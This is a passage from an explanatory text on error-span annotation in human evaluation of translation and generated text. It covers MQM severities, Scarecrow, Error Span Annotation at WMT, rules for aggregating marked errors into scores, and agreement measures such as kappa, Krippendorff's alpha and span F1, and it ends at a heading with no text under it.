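An annotator highlights an error, picks a group and then a category, such as Accuracy/Mistranslation, and separately chooses a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't cause a loss of meaning. A "neutral" grade covers changes that the annotator would merely prefer. Some versions of MQM add a "critical" grade, which Freitag and colleagues dropped because what counts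 as critical depends on how someone will use the translation.

Severity carries information that the category alone does not. A punctuation error is usually minor, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is major. In the English–German data, punctuation accounted for 20% of all marked errors, and only 0.2% of those were major. Mistranslations made up 33%, and 27% of them were major. In the Chinese–English data, 72% of mistranslations were major. A plain count would give punctuation errors far too much importance, so developers usually weight errors by severity when calculating a score.

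The annotators were professional translators and native speakers of the target language. Six worked on each language pair, and three of them annotated each segment. They read whole documents in order because context can change how they judge a segment. For example, a pronoun that looks fine in an isolated sentence may refer to the wrong person. Riley and colleagues describe much the same practice in 2025, with annotators seeing all the segments of a document and its translation on one screen.

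### Scarecrow: error spans for general text

MQM's accuracy categories assume a source text that fixes what the output should mean. Scarecrow was an early attempt to apply the same idea to text with no source. Dou and colleagues gave models the first sentence of a news article and had them write the next paragraph. Annotators then marked problems using ten categories:

| Group | Category | What it covers |
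|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words |
| | Off-prompt | Text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it |
| | Redundant | Repeated words, ideas or topics |
| | Self-contradiction | A conflict with another part of the text |
| | Incoherent | Confusing text that fits no other category |
| Factual errors | Bad math | Wrong calculations or conversions |
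| | Encyclopedic | Facts the annotator knows to be wrong |
| | Commonsense | Conflicts with basic knowledge of the world |
| Reader issues | Needs Google | Claims a reader would have to look up |
| | Technical jargon | Terms that require expertise |

For each span, annotators also wrote an explanation and chose one of three severity levels, from errors that barely affect quality to errors that make the text very hard to understand.

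The annotators were crowdworkers, who earned $40 for a training course with a test. Those who scored at least 90 out of 100 could annotate paragraphs for $3.50 each. Pilot studies had shown that a single worker misses many errors, so ten people annotated every paragraph. They marked more than 41,000 spans in about 1,300 paragraphs. The texts came from two sizes of GPT-2, from Grover (a model trained on news), from GPT-3 and from human journalists.

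GPT-3 made fewer factual and commonsense errors than the smaller models and wrote fewer incoherent passages. It was no better than the mid-sized models at grammar, arithmetic or staying on topic. Some of the counts are misleading on their own. The smallest model contradicted itself less than most of the others, probably because it seldom made a claim clear enough to contradict. Annotators put the most "Needs Google" and jargon marks on text by human journalists, because news is full of specific names and figures.

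The results also depended on the settings that controlled how a model chose its words. With one setting, annotators marked about as few errors in GPT-3's text as in the human articles. One of the researchers then checked a sample of 160 marks and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's text were genuine errors, compared with 9% on the human text. When annotators search good writing for errors, most of what they mark may be false alarms, so texts with similar numbers of marks can differ greatly in quality.

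### What has changed since Scarecrow

Several of Scarecrow's rules are poorly suited to the fluent text that models now write. Its severity levels mostly measure how hard a text is to understand, but the false claim "The tower is 450 metres tall" is clear and still misleads the reader. MQM's definition of a major error handles that case better. Checking such claims is a large part of annotating fluent text, but Dou and colleagues told annotators not to look up claims they were unsure about. Anyone who didn't know the tower's height would have marked the claim "Needs Google", the same label that a true but obscure figure would get.

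Newer category lists have moved towards usefulness and style. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, studied the qualities that make people dismiss writing as generic, low-quality AI output. Their annotators marked news articles, some written by people, and short answers to search queries. Structural problems, such as repetition and formulaic phrasing, appeared in 75% of texts, tone problems in 71% and irrelevant material in 69%. Factual problems appeared in 31%, though annotators may have missed many of these, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) applies error spans to the working steps of AI systems that search for information. Its categories include misread constraints, unverified evidence and settling on an answer too early.

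In translation, too, the remaining errors are subtler. Almaghout and colleagues point out that as systems improve, minor errors increasingly determine which of two close competitors is better. Annotators also agree less on minor errors. In translations from 2023, F1 between annotators was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Scarecrow's designers left the mildest grammar errors out of their analysis because including them would have reduced agreement on grammar to 0.56 (Krippendorff's alpha), while every category in the published analysis stayed above 0.6.

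### How researchers build a list of categories

Categories usually start as free comments. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and philosophers, to define "slop" and list its characteristics. The researchers assigned a code to each idea in the replies until no new codes appeared, which gave them 15. They merged codes that meant nearly the same thing, such as vagueness and low information density, and grouped the remaining codes under three themes.

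Five professional copy-editors then tried the list on ten articles and ten short answers, and met to compare their marks. They disagreed mostly about terms and working methods, and less about which passages were bad. Some took "fluency" to mean natural-sounding language, and others correct grammar. Some marked every fault and others only the most obvious. After the discussion, the researchers settled on seven categories: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone.

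In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, a language model wrote a free-text explanation of every marked error, and the explanations were then grouped in steps into broader and broader types. People checked the resulting list for duplicates, overlapping definitions and types too narrow to be useful. Each error span was assigned one primary fault from the finished list.

A pilot can also reveal that a category is missing. After their pilot, Freitag and colleagues added "Non-translation" for text where listing separate errors would be meaningless. Dou and colleagues wanted categories that an ordinary person could learn in one or two hours, and ran several pilots in which 30 workers produced 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs.

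### The cost of each extra category

Annotators need a definition, examples and practice for every category. Scarecrow's training had a separate exercise for each of its ten categories. More elaborate schemes need specialists, and Kocmi and colleagues paid translators with MQM experience twice the usual hourly wage. Choosing a category also takes time. In Error Span Annotation, their alternative to MQM, annotators mark each error's severity but not its category, then give an overall score. The median time per segment was 34 seconds, compared with 49 for MQM, although different people did the two tasks.

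Categories also give annotators another way to disagree. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports how well two people's error marks matched on the same summaries. For longer summaries, F1 was 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match and 0.20 when the error type also had to be the same. For shorter summaries, it fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Different personal standards can't fully explain this, because people are also inconsistent with themselves. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work two months later, the new marks overlapped with the old ones in 29% of cases and also matched in severity and detailed category in only 8%.

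Some categories cost more than others. Almaghout and colleagues give these figures for MQM annotations from 2023:

| What had to match | F1 between people |
|---|---|
| Any overlapping span | 0.51 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 |
| Grammar | 0.18 |
| Terminology inappropriate for context | 0.07 |
| Name format | 0.04 |
| Currency format | 0.04 |

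Annotators tend to agree least on rare categories, but rarity isn't the only cause of disagreement. Annotators used "awkward" more often than "omission" but agreed on it about half as well, presumably because awkwardness is a matter of degree.

Merging weak categories would raise agreement, and Freitag and colleagues write that it might have been better to combine all their locale format categories into one. However, wrong name formats made up 6% of the errors in their Chinese–English data, and three quarters of those were major. A single locale category would have hidden this specific problem, which developers could fix. A category is therefore more worth keeping if someone would act on it than if it only completes the list.

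### One standard or many opinions

Whether disagreement between annotators is a fault depends on what they are asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard for annotators to apply, whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own views, as a survey does.

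The researchers tested the difference by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

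Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The third group agreed no better than the first, so asking people to apply a standard did not improve agreement until the guidelines spelled the standard out. The same seems likely for error categories with only a one-line definition.

Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that someone applied the rules wrongly or that the rules have a gap, either of which the project team can correct. Under descriptive guidelines, it may reflect a real difference of opinion, which is what the project set out to collect. A majority vote would then discard that difference. Descriptive projects also need many more annotators, since three people can't represent the range of views in a population.

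Kocmi and colleagues call MQM prescriptive and their own method, which marks spans without categories, descriptive. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Freitag and colleagues deliberately kept their MQM guidelines short and relied on translators' judgement for decisions such as whether to convert inches into centimetres. Some of the disagreement in MQM data therefore comes from decisions the guidelines left open rather than from annotator error. Shaib and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their annotators first gave a personal verdict on whether a text was slop, and barely agreed (kappa between −0.12 and 0.11). They then marked spans using categories whose meaning they had discussed.

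A clear rule can lead annotators to agree almost unanimously even where quality is otherwise hard to judge. In the data that Almaghout and colleagues analysed, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The guidelines required a score of zero for the wrong variant of a language, and annotators followed them. Agreement on scores was above 0.90 for Egyptian Arabic, but below 0.67 for nearly all other languages. Without the rule, some annotators might well have given a good score to an accurate translation in the wrong variant.

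With spans, a project must also separate differences of opinion from oversights. Showing annotators each other's marks helps. Riley and colleagues gave translators another person's annotations to revise. For Chinese–English, the translators left 62% of the marks unchanged and deleted 25%; for English–German, they left 67% unchanged and deleted 21%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore probably oversight, but the translators may have kept some marks out of deference. The researchers had also planted false errors among the marks in one document per language pair, and the translators left 13% of these unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German.

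## Turning marked errors into a score for the response

To compare two answers by their marked errors, a team needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the labels on each answer into one score. Even if two annotators agree on every mark in the Eiffel Tower answer, they haven't decided whether it is better than an answer that gives the right height but makes six minor errors.

### Four rules applied to one answer

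In the tower answer, the annotator marked one major error, the height of 450 metres, and two minor ones, the repeated dates and the remark about cafés. The usual rule for MQM data adds up the errors with fixed weights:

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

The answer gets −5 − 2 = −7. If the scheme has a tag for omissions and the annotator counts the missing stairs as a major one, the score drops to −12. A response with no marks gets 0, the best possible score, and there is no lowest possible score. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), a Google paper on automatic scoring, gives the same weights as the general practice. Freitag and colleagues' original version makes two exceptions, deducting 25 points for text too garbled to count as a translation and only 0.1 for a minor punctuation error.

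A project can also ask the same yes/no question about every unit and take the mean:

score = (units that pass) ÷ (all units)

Four of the five sentences are true, including the one about cafés, which is irrelevant but not false. The answer therefore gets 4/5, or 0.8, for factuality. Relevance and repetition would each need a separate question, and the missing stairs don't affect the score.

A stricter rule fails the whole response if a single unit fails:

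score = 1 if every unit passes, otherwise 0

Because of the false height, the answer gets 0.

In the last option, the annotator marks the errors and then chooses an overall score without a formula, for example from 0 to 100. One person might give the tower answer 50 because most of it is true. A second person might give it 30 because it gets one of the user's three questions wrong and ignores another.

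Suppose the model had written its five sentences out twice. Leaving aside the penalty for the new repetition, the scores would change like this:

| Rule | Original answer | Same text twice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of errors | −7 | −14 |
| Share of true sentences | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One false sentence fails the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Overall score after marking | Annotator decides | Annotator decides |

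### What the rules assume about length and importance

The weighted sum adds a penalty for each error, so a long response usually scores worse than a short one with the same density of errors. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a translation with two major errors, which scores −10. If the source text and translation were both twice as long and the same errors were repeated, the score would be −20. Length matters less when all systems translate the same text, because their outputs have similar lengths. Answers to an open question can differ greatly in length, and a blank answer to the tower question would get a perfect 0 unless the annotator could tag omissions.

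Dividing the sum by the number of words removes the penalty for length, but it lets a model improve its score by adding correct text without fixing its errors. The mean has the same weakness. Five more true sentences about the tower would raise the factuality score from 0.8 to 0.9, and the height would still be wrong. The mean also depends on how the designer divides the text. Sentence 1 makes three claims, about who built the tower, when work began and when it ended. If the designer counted claims instead of sentences, the answer might have nine units, eight of them true, for a score of 0.89.

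A plain mean also gives every unit equal weight, so the height the user asked for counts no more than the unrequested cafés. The weighted sum distinguishes two levels of importance, but only roughly, because five minor errors always count as much as one major error.

Under the one-error rule, a response fails if it has any marked error, regardless of how many there are or how severe they are. Longer responses fail more often because they contain more units. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a five-sentence answer passes 77% of the time and a ten-sentence answer 60%. The rule suits cases where any error makes the response unusable, such as instructions for dosing a drug. It also requires very reliable annotators, because one false alarm fails a good response. When Dou and colleagues checked Scarecrow marks, only 9% of the marks on human-written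 text were genuine errors, so many sound articles would have failed.

An annotator who gives an overall score can adjust for length and importance case by case, but nobody can see how they did it, and two annotators may do it differently.

### Error Span Annotation

Error Span Annotation (ESA), Kocmi and colleagues' alternative to MQM, combines marked errors with an overall score. The annotator marks errors by severity alone and then moves a slider from 0 to 100. Labels on the slider describe four points:

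- 0: no meaning preserved
- 33: some meaning preserved, with significant parts missing
- 66: most meaning preserved, with few grammar mistakes
- 100: perfect meaning and grammar

The slider score is the official score, and a system's score is the average of its segments' slider scores. The spans can still be used for other analyses, including a weighted sum.

The tutorial for annotators shows how the two scores can diverge. It asks people to judge English versions of a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside", and then a longer translation that is stilted but has no particular word to mark. The weighted sums here are calculated from the marks that the tutorial prescribes:

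| Translation | Marks | Weighted sum | Slider score in the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog ran outside." | None | 0 | 100 |
| "The dog walked outside." | One minor | −1 | 80 |
| "The dog stayed inside." | One major | −5 | 20 |
| The stilted translation | None | 0 | About 70 |

The sum is the same for the perfect translation and the stilted one. With the slider, the annotator can score the stilted one lower by deducting points for a fault that runs through the whole text.

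### How well ESA ranked systems

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event at which many systems translate the same texts and people judge the results. The data contained 207 segments, each translated by 12 machine translation systems and one human translator. Eight bilingual annotators and, separately, ten translators from another vendor used ESA. Ten professionals with MQM experience annotated the same material with MQM. The analysis covered 2,027 of the 2,691 translated segments, because earlier WMT annotators had not judged the rest by both of the methods the researchers wanted to compare.

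The main test was whether each method ranked the systems in the same order as the original MQM annotations from 2023, which the researchers used as the reference. ESA and the new round of MQM each agreed with the reference on 74 of the 78 possible pairs of the thirteen systems (94.9%). Direct assessment, an older method in which annotators give a score from 0 to 100 without marking anything, did clearly worse.

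This is a good result for ESA, because a reference made with MQM should, if anything, favour MQM. But with only 78 pairs, each pair changes the figure by 1.3 percentage points, so the trial was too small to detect a slight difference between the methods. Some pairs were presumably also easy to rank, with one system far better than the other.

ESA did less well when the researchers ignored the slider and calculated scores from the marked spans with the 5-to-1 weights. The ranking of systems was further from the reference, and so were the scores of individual segments. The table shows the second comparison, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the segments in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated:

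| Scores compared with the reference | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| ESA slider, first group | 0.227 |
| ESA spans, first group | 0.170 |
| ESA slider, second group | 0.250 |
| ESA spans, second group | 0.236 |
| New MQM annotations | 0.189 |
| Direct assessment | 0.209 |

All these values are low, so no method reliably predicted how the reference annotators would order individual segments. The slider's advantage over the spans was large in the first group and small in the second. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the spans did worse than the new MQM annotations at ranking systems because the ESA annotators lacked MQM experience. If so, a weighted sum may work better with specialists than it did here.

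ESA also took less time than MQM, by about 31% or 24% depending on the calculation. The 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM mentioned earlier, which give the 31% figure, are averages of each annotator's median. Pooling all annotators' segments before taking the median gives 29 and 38 seconds, or about 24% less time. Both percentages are estimates, since some annotators took breaks of up to several hours in the middle of their work.

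### Whether annotators agree more with ESA

Kocmi and colleagues also conclude that ESA produces higher agreement than MQM, both between different annotators and when the same annotators repeat their work after two months. Their own figures only partly support this. Besides Kendall's tau, they report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and how often an annotator marked any error in a segment where the other annotation had one:

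| Comparison | Measure | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotators, two months apart | Kendall's tau | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| | Pearson's correlation | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| | Error marked again | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Different annotators | Kendall's tau | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| | Pearson's correlation | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| | Error marked by both | 66.6% | 40.1% |

The paper's text describes every ESA score as higher, but Kendall's tau for the same annotators favours MQM. The two correlations can differ because Pearson's depends on the size of the gaps between scores, whereas Kendall's tau uses only their order. A few terrible translations that an annotator marks down heavily both times can therefore raise Pearson's a lot. The evidence on whether people are more consistent with themselves under ESA is mixed.

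Agreement between different annotators was higher for ESA on every measure, but the two methods weren't tested under the same conditions. For ESA, the researchers compared two groups who worked in the same interface. For MQM, they compared their new annotations with the original 2023 ones, which were made in another interface with the translations in a different order. The 2023 annotators had also marked 3.37 errors per segment, compared with 0.53 in the new round. Some of the low agreement on MQM probably comes from these differences and not from the method.

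With ESA, two different groups agreed with each other more (Kendall's tau of 0.254) than annotators agreed with their own earlier work (0.149). One would expect the opposite, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single figure here. The trial is better evidence that ESA ranks systems about as well as MQM, in less time and without specialists, than that it makes annotators more consistent.

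### Why scoring after marking might work

Kocmi and colleagues' explanation is that marking errors "primes" the annotator. By the time annotators reach the slider, they have read the text closely and can see their own highlights, so they are less likely to score on a vague impression. WMT (2025) defines an ESA score as a direct assessment primed by marking spans.

The annotators' slider scores reflect the errors they marked. Kocmi and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the errors to the scores, and the best fit counted a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one, almost exactly the conventional ratio. The number of major errors had a correlation of −0.52 with the slider score, compared with −0.20 for minor errors. Dividing the counts by segment length weakened the correlations to −0.37 and −0.13. In these data, annotators seem to have reacted more to the number of errors than to their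 density.

The marks don't fully determine the score, however. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, found a correlation of −0.69 between the number of marked spans and the ESA score in WMT's 2025 data, so the number of spans explains about half of the variation in scores. In the 2024 trial, the second ESA group marked more than twice as many errors per segment as the first (1.00 against 0.45) but gave slightly higher scores on average (84.5 against 81.8). A weighted sum would have made the same translations look about twice as bad based on the second group's marks. Having annotators set the score on a slider seems to have removed much of the effect of differences in how readily they mark small faults.

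Having annotators score the whole translation themselves can make up for errors they fail to mark. ESA annotators give this score directly, while MQM calculates it from the marked errors, so an unmarked error doesn't affect it. To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked the damaged passage only 56% of the time, but they gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases. MQM annotators marked the passage 76% of the time, but the damaged version got a lower score in only 78% of cases.

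None of this isolates the effect of marking errors before scoring, which would require similar annotators to score the same translations with and without marking errors. The trial's direct assessment scores came from a separate campaign with other annotators, so part of ESA's advantage may be due to differences between the annotators. Hosking and colleagues' experiment offers indirect support for marking first, since overall ratings followed errors more closely when the raters had just checked for errors.

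Priming may also inflate some scores. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that literary texts received the highest scores of any domain. They suggest that annotators who have just searched for errors may give a high score to a translation that has none, even if it loses the author's voice. Another explanation they offer is that the organisers selected especially difficult texts for the news, speech and social media domains but not for the literary one.

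### ESA at WMT in 2025

WMT first used ESA in 2024 and had made it the standard method by 2025. That year, annotators used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, and MQM for the other two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. The ESA results used two annotations of each segment, and a system's score was the plain average over segments. Because this average gives every segment equal weight, whatever its length, the organisers aimed for segments of about 100 words and a similar number of segments in each domain, so that no domain would dominate.

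The campaign also shows what can go wrong with a weighted sum. The table gives the average number of marked errors for two target languages, both translated from the same English test set, and the sum that these averages imply:

| Target language | Minor errors per segment | Major errors per segment | Weighted sum | Range of system scores under ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 0.2 | 1.2 | −6.2 | 0.5 to 9.8 |
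| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | −11.7 | 10.5 to 87.5 |

The Maasai translations look better on summed error penalties, even though the annotators' own scores rated them nearly worthless and many were in Swahili. An annotator can cover a useless passage with one highlight, which adds 5 penalty points, while a decent translation with a dozen small faults gets 12. Different annotators scored different languages, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but that can't plausibly explain a gap this wide. Freitag and colleagues' scheme includes a 25-point penalty for non-translations to handle this sort of text.

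Annotation speed and agreement varied a great deal between languages. Annotators spent an average of 23 seconds per segment on Ukrainian and 101 on Italian. Correlations between annotators ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. About half of the Egyptian Arabic systems scored below 4 out of 100, so annotators probably had little to disagree about. The correlation for Maasai may be low partly because almost every translation scored near the bottom of the scale, which left little variation in the scores. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues found that neither the speed of annotation nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement.

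WMT's annotators also appear to leave many errors unmarked. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA marks with those of highly skilled translators using a more detailed method called RATE. The RATE annotators found 90% of the errors WMT's annotators marked, but WMT's annotators found only 21% of the errors in the RATE data. New ESA annotations collected for the study covered 52% of the RATE errors, so much of the gap seems to come from who did the work and how carefully. Some of the extra RATE marks may also be matters of taste.

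According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), RATE's annotators grade each error on five levels of severity and give separate scores for accuracy and fluency, but a formula calculates the overall score from the severities. MQM also calculates its score from severities, but with fewer levels. This approach should work best when annotators find nearly all the errors, since the formula uses only the errors they mark.

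### The 2026 version: several translations at once

For 2026, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive form of human evaluation, in which annotators see competing translations side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the method. Annotators still mark minor and major errors and then score each translation from 0 to 100, but the scale now moves in steps of 5 and has five bands with descriptions. A score of 45 to 60, for instance, means that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. The guidelines also include a version of the one-error rule, under which annotators mark all of a translation in the wrong language as a major error and give it 0.

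The researchers tested the two changes separately on English–Japanese translations. With one translation on the screen, the new scale and clearer instructions reduced the average gap between two annotators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Annotators marked more errors and took slightly longer, 167 seconds per segment instead of 151.

In a larger test with different annotators and ten sets of translations, one of them human, the researchers varied how many translations appeared together. Showing three instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, since people read the source text only once. It also narrowed the gap between annotators from 20.0 to 17.0 points, but annotators' consistency with their own earlier scores didn't improve. Showing four brought no further gain, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend three.

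When annotators see several translations at once, the score they give one may depend on the others. Zouhar and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, with a translation scoring about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. The format had a larger effect on overall score levels. All ten sets of translations averaged 1.6 to 6.5 points higher when annotators saw three at once than when they saw one, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. Teams should therefore be careful about comparing ESA scores from 2025 with contrastive ones from 2026, even though both run from 0 to 100.

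Kanojia and colleagues count 561,481 marked spans in the data released from the 2026 campaign. Of these, 49% are major, and none has a category. About one in eight has no length, because the annotator marked a point where something was missing. A scoring rule based on the share of text marked would ignore these. WMT (2026) also uses the spans as the answer key in a contest for software that detects translation errors, so mistakes in the human marks will affect which programs appear to work best.

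A system's overall score also depends on how its segment scores are averaged. Kanojia and colleagues entered machine translations that software had picked from many candidates. Their entry scored 75.8 and came 13th of 44 when averaged over segments. When they averaged the segments within each document and then averaged the documents, it scored 67.4 and came 20th.

The difference comes from how the organisers divided the texts. Each spoken document was a single segment, while a software document had about 25 on average. Spoken material therefore made up 20% of the entry's segments but 66% of its documents, and the entry did worst on it, averaging 63.2 compared with 86.8 for software. Other systems also changed rank, including machine translations that people had corrected by hand, which came eighth by segments and second by documents from the same human judgements.

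## How agreement is measured and why annotators mark different spans

The agreement figures quoted so far come from several formulas, so they aren't directly comparable. The same set of marks can score 0.80 on one version of kappa and below zero on another.

### Percent agreement and correction for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. An item is anything both of them had to label, such as a sentence to be marked "error" or "no error". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that this figure can overestimate reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the others. For example, two annotators who nearly always choose "no error" will often agree by chance.

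Kappa coefficients subtract the matches that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement:

| Coefficient | Annotators per item | Estimate of chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | For each label, multiply the two annotators' own rates of using it, then add up the products |
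| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | For each label, square its overall rate across all annotators, then add up the squares |
| Randolph's kappa | Two or more | 1 ÷ number of labels |

With more than two annotators, observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three people flag a sentence, one of the three pairs agrees, so the sentence contributes 1/3.

Randolph's kappa assumes that annotators who guess would choose every label equally often. For two annotators, it equals an older coefficient called S, and James points out that S doesn't account for how common each label is.

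Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement)

It works with missing labels and with numerical scales, where a gap between 1 and 5 can count as more disagreement than a gap between 1 and 2.

### Why rare errors can make labels look reliable

Suppose two annotators check the same 100 sentences. Each flags five, and they never flag the same one. They disagree on ten sentences and agree that the other 90 are fine, so percent agreement is 90%.

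For Randolph's kappa, chance agreement with two labels is 0.5:

(0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

For Cohen's kappa, two people who each choose "no error" 95% of the time would agree by luck on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of the sentences:

(0.900 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 ≈ −0.05

Two of the three figures look excellent even though the annotators have not agreed on any error. The next table shows what happens as they start to flag the same sentences. The last column uses F1, which here is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, so it ignores sentences that nobody flagged.

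| Sentences flagged by both | Percent agreement | Randolph's kappa | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cohen's kappa and F1 reflect how much annotators agree on errors, but they depend on very few sentences. A single shared flag changes Cohen's kappa by about 0.2, which is a good reason to report a confidence interval, as James advises.

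Dividing text into smaller units tends to make errors rarer as a share of the units, which alone can raise percent agreement and Randolph's kappa. Suppose the 100 sentences come from ten answers of ten sentences each, and each annotator's flags fall in five different answers. The annotators agree perfectly on which answers contain an error if they flagged the same five, and disagree about all ten if they flagged opposite halves. In both cases, sentence-level agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80. Anyone comparing sentence labels with whole-answer labels, for instance in studies of medical answers, therefore has to check how common errors were at each level.

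The same effect appears in real data. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), annotators marked personal information and labelled whether it revealed a confidential attribute. They agreed on that label 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.30 because one answer dominated. When the researchers counted characters instead of spans, kappa rose to 0.86. They note that character-level scores are more optimistic because text that nobody marked also counts as agreement.

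### Measuring the overlap between spans

When annotators highlight freely, there is no fixed list of items to compare. Kasner and colleagues rule out Cohen's kappa for this reason, since two people can mark different numbers of spans in different places. Researchers commonly count characters instead:

character-level F1 = 2 × characters marked by both ÷ (characters marked by A + characters marked by B)

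If annotator A marks characters 1–20 of a sentence and annotator B marks characters 11–40, they share 10 characters, so F1 is 2 × 10 ÷ (20 + 30) = 0.4. WMT's version of the measure, which *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) also uses, gives half credit where the severities differ. If A calls the error minor and B calls it major, F1 falls to 0.2, even though both agree that the sentence has an error.

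Other definitions of agreement give other results for the same two marks:

| What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical spans | 0 |
| Shared characters, half credit for different severities | F1 of 0.2 |
| Each character marked or unmarked, corrected for chance | Cohen's kappa of 0.21 |
| Shared characters, severity ignored | F1 of 0.4 |
| Each character marked or unmarked | 70% |
| Any overlap between two spans | F1 of 1 |
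| Whether the sentence has an error | Full agreement |

The choice of rule also changes agreement scores on real annotations. *Beyond Prompts* compares one automatic evaluator's marks with those of human experts under three rules. F1 was 47% when any overlap counted as a match and 37% when credit depended on the amount of overlap. It was 54% when a language model decided which marks described the same error. James reports that span measures have no standard scale for what counts as a good score, so they are most useful for comparing annotators who worked on the same task under the same rule.

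Character-level F1 works poorly on good text. If A marks one comma and B marks nothing, F1 is 0, the same as if A had marked the entire sentence. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, regard this as a serious defect because translations without errors are becoming more common. Their alternative, SoftF1, compares the severity each annotation assigns to every character and accounts for the text's length. When only one person marks an error in a 100-character sentence, SoftF1 is 0.82 for a 20-character major error and over 0.99 for a one-character minor error.

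Unlike F1, SoftF1 counts unmarked text. For the marks on characters 1–20 and 11–40, it gives 0.76 instead of F1's 0.4 if both annotators chose "major". Kasner and colleagues use F1 for overlap and a separate score for texts in which at least one person marked nothing: 1 ÷ (1 + the number of marks the other person made). This score is 0.5 if the other person made one mark and 0.33 if they made two.

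### Krippendorff's alpha for unitising and the gamma measure

F1 does not correct for chance agreement. Two people who each highlight a random 30% of a long text would get an F1 of about 0.3. Two other measures, both more elaborate, address this.

"Unitising" means choosing the units as well as labelling them. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, extends alpha to this task. The basic idea is to measure the mismatch between annotators' units, then divide it by the mismatch expected if the same units were placed at random. He offers several coefficients for different parts of the disagreement.

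In his worked example, two people mark nine units in one text and give each a value from 1 to 5. Two pairs of units match exactly, two pairs overlap partly, and one unit has no partner. The coefficients range from 0.34 to 0.74:

| What the coefficient covers | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Marked or unmarked, over the whole text | 0.34 |
| Position and value of units, ignoring text that neither person marked | 0.49 |
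| Position alone, ignoring text that neither person marked | 0.52 |
| Values where both people marked something, treated as unrelated categories | 0.46 |
| Values where both people marked something, treated as points on a scale | 0.74 |

A project that records severity on five levels could use these figures to find out whether its annotators disagree about where the errors are or how bad they are. Here they would disagree little about severity and much more about location. A single F1 score can't show this, although Kasner and colleagues partly address this by calculating F1 twice, with and without requiring the same category.

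The gamma measure pairs the two annotators' marks so that the total difference in position and category is as small as possible, then compares that total with what chance would produce. Because it pairs marks before scoring them, it can give credit for nearby marks that don't overlap. If one annotator marks "450" in the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the other marks "metres", F1 is 0, but gamma can treat the two marks as the same error.

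Gamma has a maximum of 1 and no lower limit. It is undefined when either person marked nothing, so Kasner and colleagues had to leave such texts out. It therefore suits texts with many marks better than answers with few or no errors. Values vary widely by task. Annotators of legal language in US Supreme Court opinions averaged 0.67 in *CuRIAM* (2023), while Kasner and colleagues cite 0.31 for experts who marked propaganda techniques in news articles.

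### Four causes of low overlap

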